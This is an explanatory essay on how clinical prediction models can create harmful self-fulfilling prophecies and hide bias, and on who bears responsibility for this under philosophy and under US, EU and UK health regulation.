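A model that predicts missed appointments can be proved wrong when a patient shows up. But when doctors use a prediction to decide whom to treat, their decision can cause the predicted outcome. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out when this harms patients without making the model appear to perform any worse.

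Their main example is hypothetical. A cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients who are near the end of life. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops treating them, even though fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

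In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing tumours. With radiotherapy, 60 of the patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Without it, 60 of the patients with slow-growing tumours still survive that long, but only 20 of those with fast-growing tumours do.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
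|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Share of survivors whom the model ranked higher | 60% | 75% |
| Share of those who died whom the model ranked lower | 60% | 67% |
| Average of the two shares (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The last row shows how well the model separates patients who survive from those who die, on the usual scale where 0.5 is chance. It can be calculated here by averaging two shares because the model makes only two predictions. The model appears to have improved from 0.60 to 0.71, even though twenty more people have died.

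A calibration check would reveal that something had changed, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But if the centre retrains the model on its new records, the model will predict 20%, and its predictions will match the outcomes again. The new records will no longer contain evidence that radiotherapy used to save some of these patients.

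*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood when the lungs fail. A hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so she doesn't get the machine, and she dies. After several years of such decisions, developers retrain the model, which now predicts 0% for patients like her. Even if ECMO has improved, nobody at the hospital will find out whether it could help these patients.

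A helpful model can look less accurate after a hospital adopts it. Suppose a model predicts that 40 of 100 patients with serious infections will develop dangerously low blood pressure. Staff treat all 100 early, and only 15 develop it. The model now seems to overestimate the risk, although its warnings may have protected 25 people. A hospital that judged models only by their accuracy in use might keep the radiotherapy model and stop using this one.

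If doctors have treated a group badly, an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for that group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that doctors who then withhold a scarce treatment because of the prediction will cause further harm. In the records, the new deaths will look like further evidence that treating these patients is pointless, and the model will pass an audit that checks only whether its predictions come true.

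The mathematical proof covers a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. It doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real hospitals. But doctors already knew of the problem from coma care. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes how doctors may withdraw life support because they predict a bad outcome, and the patient then dies, so nobody will ever know if the prediction was wrong.

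*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses a partial remedy, which is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Van Amsterdam's team and Balcarcel's team prefer trials in which some doctors or hospitals use the model and others don't. Researchers can then compare what happens to the patients, and the model's accuracy is secondary. Such trials are slow and expensive, and a model may be out of date by the time they finish.

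### Who can buy, test and change a model

Few hospitals could run such a trial on their own, and many, especially in rural and deprived areas, don't even check their models for bias. Runquist (2026) argues in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* that health systems are still adopting AI faster than they are building the means to detect unfairness. He is writing for health system leaders because they decide what to buy, install and monitor. His article includes a checklist to use before buying a tool, sample contract clauses and a tiered approach for small hospitals and "safety-net" hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured patients.

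Someone still has to understand the answers to a checklist. *From Awareness to Action* (Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab, 2026) surveyed 73 researchers who use machine learning in Dutch public health, 20 of them based in hospitals. About 70% had little or no access to training on fairness, and 79% rated their own understanding as moderate at best. Formal fairness assessments were rare. The sample was small and not random, but the respondents work with such models in a rich country with good data, so a small rural hospital with no data scientists is unlikely to do better.

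Even a hospital that finds a problem may be unable to fix it. If its supplier controls the model, the hospital can usually choose a threshold and decide what happens to flagged patients, but it can't choose a new label or retrain the model. In the care-management case, building a version with a better label required the manufacturer's cooperation. Colleges that buy software to predict which students will drop out have the same difficulty. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report in *Fairness Theatre* that contracts generally forbid colleges to inspect or alter the model, and that six methods of adjusting its scores afterwards moved errors between groups without consistently reducing them.

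Hospitals have one option that doesn't depend on the supplier. The hospital in the care-management study could have kept the commercial score and still enrolled many more Black patients by using predictions of illness to choose among people with similar scores. But Obermeyer and colleagues built those predictions, and a hospital without researchers like them wouldn't have any to use.

### Tools with support behind them

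A change to an algorithm can narrow a gap in care if it has enough support. The clearest case is the change to the kidney equation. After a national order made hospitals restore the waiting time that Black candidates had lost, their transplant rate rose sharply, while other candidates' rate hardly changed.

Eye screening is a promising but less complete example. In the Tanzanian trial, many more patients reached a specialist when software gave staff a result to discuss on the spot. But the trial didn't compare richer and poorer patients, so it can't show that the gap between them narrowed. It does suggest the software would narrow the gap between places if health services introduced it first where patients wait longest for results.

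Contra Costa also had staff to act on its risk model's predictions, and everyone in that trial had a low income. If wealthier residents went into hospital as often as before, the 11% fall in admissions narrowed the gap between them and the county's poorer residents. But Fierce Healthcare reports that the reduction in hospital use saved only about $3.4 million, or 17% of the programme's annual cost. A county that runs such a programme only to save money will probably close it, even if it helps patients.

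## Who is responsible, and what the law requires of them

When a county closes a care programme that works, or a hospital buys a score it cannot test, patients may go without care even though nobody meant to harm them. Philosophers disagree about who is responsible in such cases, but lawmakers have to settle the question in practice by choosing whose conduct to regulate.

### Fault and connection

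The usual way to assign responsibility is to look back, find out who caused the harm, and ask whether that person was at fault. Young called this the liability model. According to Lin and Chen, it requires that the person had enough control over what happened and knew what she was doing, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. Someone who meets both conditions may deserve blame or punishment.

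Clinical algorithms can make both conditions hard to meet. So many people and technologies contribute to a model that perhaps no one controls the result, and even the engineers may be unable to explain a particular score. Some philosophers therefore speak of a "responsibility gap", a harm for which nobody meets the conditions.

In the care-management case, this gap was fairly small. The manufacturer had full control over the label, and anyone could see that the model predicted cost without understanding how it worked. The manufacturer's better excuse was ignorance, since Obermeyer thinks nobody in the field had noticed the bias before his team's study. It is much harder to hold anyone responsible for the lower spending on Black patients. That came from many decisions by employers, insurers, doctors and officials, most of whom controlled very little and knew nothing of the overall effect.

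Young developed another model, the social connection model, in response to the campaign against clothing sweatshops. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt doesn't run the factory, but her purchase is one of millions that keep it going. Under Young's model, everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it. Young separated this responsibility, which concerns what people should do next, from blame. People can meet this responsibility only by acting together, because nobody can change a social structure alone.

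Lin and Chen conclude that nearly everyone bears some responsibility for AI bias, including people who only use AI services or let others decide how to build them. Spreading responsibility this widely could lead to nobody acting, but Lin and Chen respond that people can share a duty without having equal duties, and that what each person should do depends on their social position.

### Four guides for seven actors

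Young suggested considering people's power, privilege, interest and collective ability. People with power over a structure should use that power. People with privilege, who benefit from the structure, should put their extra resources into changing it. People harmed by the structure have a special interest in changing it, and they know from experience how it works. People with collective ability belong to a group that can already act together, such as a union or a professional society.

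Suppose a small firm develops a score that predicts patients' costs. A software company sells the score as part of its medical records system, and a hospital uses the score to choose patients for a care programme that an insurer pays for. The table applies Young's guides to this case.

| Actor | Most relevant guide | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Power over the label | Predict illness instead of cost, and publish results for each group |
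| Vendor | Privilege, because it profits from each sale | Tell hospitals what the score predicts and let them test it |
| Hospital | Power over the threshold and the programme | Track who gets a place, who takes it up and who gets better |
| Insurer | Privilege, because it spends less when sick patients go without care | Pay for transport and for more places |
| Clinician | Collective ability, through professional societies | Report patients whom the score misses, and press for better guidelines |
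| Regulator | Power over every vendor and hospital | Require disclosure and independent tests |
| Patient group | Interest in better care | Explain why people miss appointments, and campaign for change |

An actor can have a large duty without having done anything wrong. The insurer didn't choose the label, but it gains from the low spending and has the money to act. The patient group's duty is more awkward, because its members have the least time and money to spare. Young's reason for including them is sound, since a hospital that plans without them may never learn that the last bus leaves at four. But that reason supports paying them for their help more than it supports expecting them to give it for free.

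The history of the kidney equation fits the guides well. The National Kidney Foundation and the kidney doctors' society used their collective ability to agree on an equation without race. The transplant network used its power to order hospitals to restore Black patients' lost waiting time. Health systems that could choose whether to adopt the equation have done so unevenly, which suggests that organizations act on a shared duty sooner when somebody can order them to.

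Lin and Chen acknowledge that some critics find the idea of shared responsibility too vague. The hospital in the table can learn from the guides that it should use its power, but not whether to spend its money on a better score or on evening appointments. The philosopher Robin Zheng suggests that people start instead from their social roles, such as doctor, teacher or citizen. This is easier to follow, but a data scientist whose job is to improve detection rates could do it very well and leave the structure unchanged.

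### Whether to give up on blame

Young avoided blame partly because it makes people defend their innocence instead of working on the problem. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that people who fail to carry out a duty to act are at fault once the time to act has passed. If a company had a duty to fix its product last year and did nothing, it is now at fault for that failure. If we refuse to say so, the company can put off the work indefinitely without ever being blamed.

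The care-management case partly supports both Nussbaum and Young. A developer who sold predictions of cost as predictions of need could plead ignorance in 2015, but that excuse was much weaker by 2024, as Nussbaum's argument implies. But Obermeyer says the manufacturer became defensive once its lawyers got involved, which is the reaction Young feared. Regulators could address both points by being lenient with companies that find and report a bias and punishing those that knowingly leave one in place.

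Maeve McKeown, the political theorist who co-edited *What Is Structural Injustice?*, thinks Young asks too little of the powerful. She distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice. It is "pure" if nobody intends it and nobody can put it right. It is "avoidable" if nobody intends it but some powerful actors could put it right and don't. It is "deliberate" if powerful actors keep it going because they benefit. In avoidable and deliberate cases, McKeown holds the powerful actors morally responsible and sees everyone else's main task as putting pressure on them.

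On McKeown's account, the cost label was avoidable because the manufacturer could have chosen another from the start. Keeping it to steer expensive help away from certain patients would have been deliberate, but there is no evidence that any company did so. The lower spending on Black patients also looks largely avoidable. No single hospital could end it, but governments and large insurers could do a great deal to reduce it. McKeown's categories are more useful than a general appeal to everyone, but applying them requires evidence of what powerful organisations knew and could have done, which companies rarely publish.

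### The American rule on decision tools

American law relies mainly on liability. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". These include simple equations and flowcharts as well as AI. According to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, they also include tools for assessing risk and eligibility, so a care-management score would probably count.

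The regulation has three parts. The first, as reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, is that an organisation "must not discriminate" through its use of such tools. The second requires the organisation to make reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools use inputs that measure race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. The third requires reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies. A letter from HHS says the rule doesn't prescribe particular steps, and McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* adds that it doesn't set how often organisations must check their tools.

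These duties fall on the users of a tool, such as hospitals, doctors and health insurers. A company that only develops and sells software generally has no duty under the rule, even though it chose the label. The rule therefore governs one part of the institution around the model, the hospital's use of it, and affects the model itself only if hospitals respond by demanding better products.

The duties to find and reduce risk also depend on a tool's inputs. The care-management algorithm left out race but included age and sex, so both duties would apply to a hospital using it today. Neither would apply to a model that predicted spending from postcode and insurance alone, even if it reproduced much of the racial gap in spending. They might not apply to a model that reads X-rays either, even though software can often recognise a patient's race from an X-ray. The general ban on discrimination would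 still cover the use of both models.

According to National Law Review, the rule doesn't cover activities such as patient scheduling, billing and staffing when they are unrelated to clinical decisions. A clinic could therefore argue that the rule doesn't apply to overbooking software, even if the software makes Black patients wait longer.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 regulations that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but the rule at 92.210 still stands. In a June notice (Federal Register, 2026), HHS listed the affected provisions, which do not include 92.210, and confirmed that the others remain in force.

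### Unequal effects without intent

A second change in American law matters more for structural injustice. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. For decades, HHS regulations under Title VI also covered disparate impact, where a policy harms one group more than others without good reason. This was the closest American civil rights law came to dealing with structural injustice in health care, because regulators could act without proving that anyone intended to discriminate.

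On 23 July 2026, HHS announced that it was ending disparate-impact liability under Title VI. It will still consider statistical disparities, but only as part of the evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that the change took effect immediately, without the usual public comment period. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already barred private individuals from suing over disparate impact under Title VI, so they relied on federal agencies to act. LeadingAge concludes that they now effectively have no recourse under that law.

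HHS argues that the old provisions went beyond what Congress had written and encouraged hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". The worry about statistics has some basis, because error rates can differ between groups even when a model makes the best possible predictions. A hospital that equalises them out of fear might make care worse for some patients without improving it for anyone. But good investigators can distinguish such a case from one like the care-management algorithm, where patients with the same score were not equally ill. An intent test treats the two cases alike because nobody meant to discriminate in either.

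The new rule also removes a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race in order to reach groups they were not serving adequately. A clinic could once have cited that provision to defend adopting the race-aware scheduling method, which closed the gap in waiting times.

The July change applies only to Title VI, so the text of 92.210 stays the same. But its meaning for race is now less certain, because Section 1557 borrows its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI. A hospital accused of using a biased score could now argue that 92.210, like Title VI, covers only intentional racial discrimination.

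### Disclosure and the hospital as buyer

To comply with 92.210, a hospital needs to know what is in the software it buys. A separate federal rule helped with this from January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that companies seeking federal certification for their medical records software had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool it offered. These included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it had learned from, how well it worked and its known risks. The companies also had to manage those risks. Unlike 92.210, this rule covered design choices directly, though it only required companies to describe them.

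The government is now withdrawing the AI "model card" requirements. In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that runs the certification programme, finalised a deregulatory package called HTI-5. ONC originally proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, along with all of the model card requirements. The final version removes only 14 criteria but still drops the model card requirements. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports projected savings of $1.55 billion for the whole package, not just the AI provisions.

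According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the package takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and a few amendments take effect on 1 January 2027. The disclosure rule is therefore still formally in force in early December, but only for a few more weeks.

The combined result is that a hospital keeps its duty to look for discriminatory tools, while the companies that know most about those tools lose their duty to describe them. This is the opposite of what Young's guides recommend, because it leaves the burden with the party that has less power over the design.

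Disclosure also had limits. The manufacturer of the care-management algorithm never hid that the algorithm predicted cost, and hospitals bought it anyway. A model card helps only if the buyer understands why it matters what the model was trained to predict.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Runquist advises health systems to set up oversight before using a tool, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical work, and make disparities visible. He assigns particular decisions to particular leaders so that someone is clearly responsible for checking bias, and he considers how well his advice holds up as federal requirements shrink. A contract can go further than 92.210 because it can bind the vendor to share test results, allow audits or correct a faulty label. A large hospital group may have the bargaining power to get such terms, but a small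 rural hospital, which is also less able to test the software itself, will usually have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

### Europe's duties on data and bias

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts most of its duties on developers. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body, and software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, decides who is eligible for public health care, or sets the price of health insurance.

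Developers of these systems must use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. They must examine the data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. If no other approach would work, they may process sensitive information such as ethnicity to find and correct a bias, under strict safeguards. The Act also requires developers to state their assumptions about what their data measure, which comes close to the validity testing that Jacobs and Wallach recommend. A developer who used cost as a proxy for need would have to state that assumption, so a regulator could at least challenge it.

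The Act also places limited duties on hospitals. They must monitor high-risk systems and assign trained people to oversee them. Before first using a triage system, a public hospital must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights, identify which groups it could harm, and set out what the hospital will do if that happens. This assessment could reveal that patients without a phone never get their results, but the Act doesn't require anyone to pay for a nurse to visit them.

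Most of these duties have yet to take effect. The original timetable applied them to uses such as emergency triage from August 2026 and to AI medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, a score that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device doesn't have to meet these requirements in December 2026.

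### Britain's duties on institutions

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the law requires NHS England and the regional boards that plan local care to have due regard to the need to reduce inequalities in access to services and in their outcomes (Probert, Owolabi and colleagues, 2025, *Healthcare Inequalities Improvement Programme and NHS Race and Health Observatory (RHO)*). Of all these rules, this one fits the structural view best, because it covers attendance and treatment whether or not any software is involved. It is also weak, because a board that has properly considered inequality can comply even if the gap grows. The Equality Act 2010 also bans indirect discrimination, so British patients can still challenge an unjustified policy that disadvantages their group, even if nobody intended it to.

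In practice, local organisations make most of the decisions about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his answer to a parliamentary question in January 2026, the health minister Zubir Ahmed said that the government had not centrally assessed how the growing use of AI in the NHS affects equality (Ahmed, 2026). He also said that NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, are free to choose their own tools and that the government expects those tools to be equitable for everyone they serve.

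Two sets of proposals in September 2026 would strengthen this expectation. A national commission on AI regulation in healthcare recommended introducing new tools in stages, monitoring them continuously and giving the medicines and devices regulator stronger enforcement powers, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). These recommendations mostly concern whether tools work safely once in use.

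The NHS Race and Health Observatory, an independent body that the NHS set up to tackle ethnic inequalities, published its own paper at about the same time. It wants the NHS to build racial equity into AI across its services and to involve patients from diverse communities early on (NHS Race and Health Observatory, *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI*, 2026). *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body* (Bone, 2026) presents this as a call for compulsory requirements, which could influence how tools are designed and how the NHS chooses them. But the Observatory can only make recommendations, so its paper doesn't bind any developer or trust.

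### Who gets a say

Many others share the Observatory's call for early involvement. In KFF's 2026 podcast episode *AI in Health Care*, the emergency doctor Uché Blackstock argues that the communities AI tools are meant to serve should help govern them, alongside regulators and review boards. In Young's structural view, people suffer an injustice when others make decisions about their lives without them, so participation would matter even if it never improved a model.

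The effect of participation depends largely on what participants can decide. In 1969 the American policy adviser Sherry Arnstein described participation as a ladder. She classed informing people, consulting them and giving them a few committee seats as tokenism, because officials could listen and then carry on as before. In her view, citizens had real power when they shared in the decision or could make it themselves. Most participation in healthcare AI is on the lower rungs. For example, the UK National Screening Committee's consultation on eye-screening software invited comments on a judgement that the committee will make. The community veto that the NAACP proposed in January 2026 would be near the top.

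Deliberation can produce informed and sometimes surprising answers. Lin and Chen cite the citizens' juries on AI that the UK's National Institute for Health Research organised in 2019. The jurors heard from experts and discussed whether a system should be as accurate as possible or provide explanations for its decisions. Most preferred accuracy in medical examples but wanted explanations in hiring and criminal justice. Britain's data protection regulator drew on the results in its guidance on explaining AI decisions. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) combined deliberative research with polling to inform policy.

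These exercises have influenced guidance and debate, but there is much less evidence that they have changed a clinical algorithm or made a group of patients healthier. Even the changes to the kidney equation came more from campaigning by doctors and patients' organisations than from any citizens' panel.

A veto would address the charge of tokenism but raise other problems. Somebody has to decide who speaks for a community, and its members may disagree. In the international survey on lung tests, more people preferred race-specific equations than the race-averaged one that reformers favour. A panel could also block software that would help the community it represents, such as an eye-screening system that finds more disease in every group but improves detection slightly less in that one.

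A more modest arrangement would give a panel of patients a binding say, before the hospital signs a contract, over particular decisions such as what the score should predict and what happens to people it flags. The hospital would pay the members for their time and publish what it changed in response to their decisions. The panel should have a say over the budget as well as the software. If members can only choose between two products for reading eye photographs, they cannot ask for an evening clinic instead.
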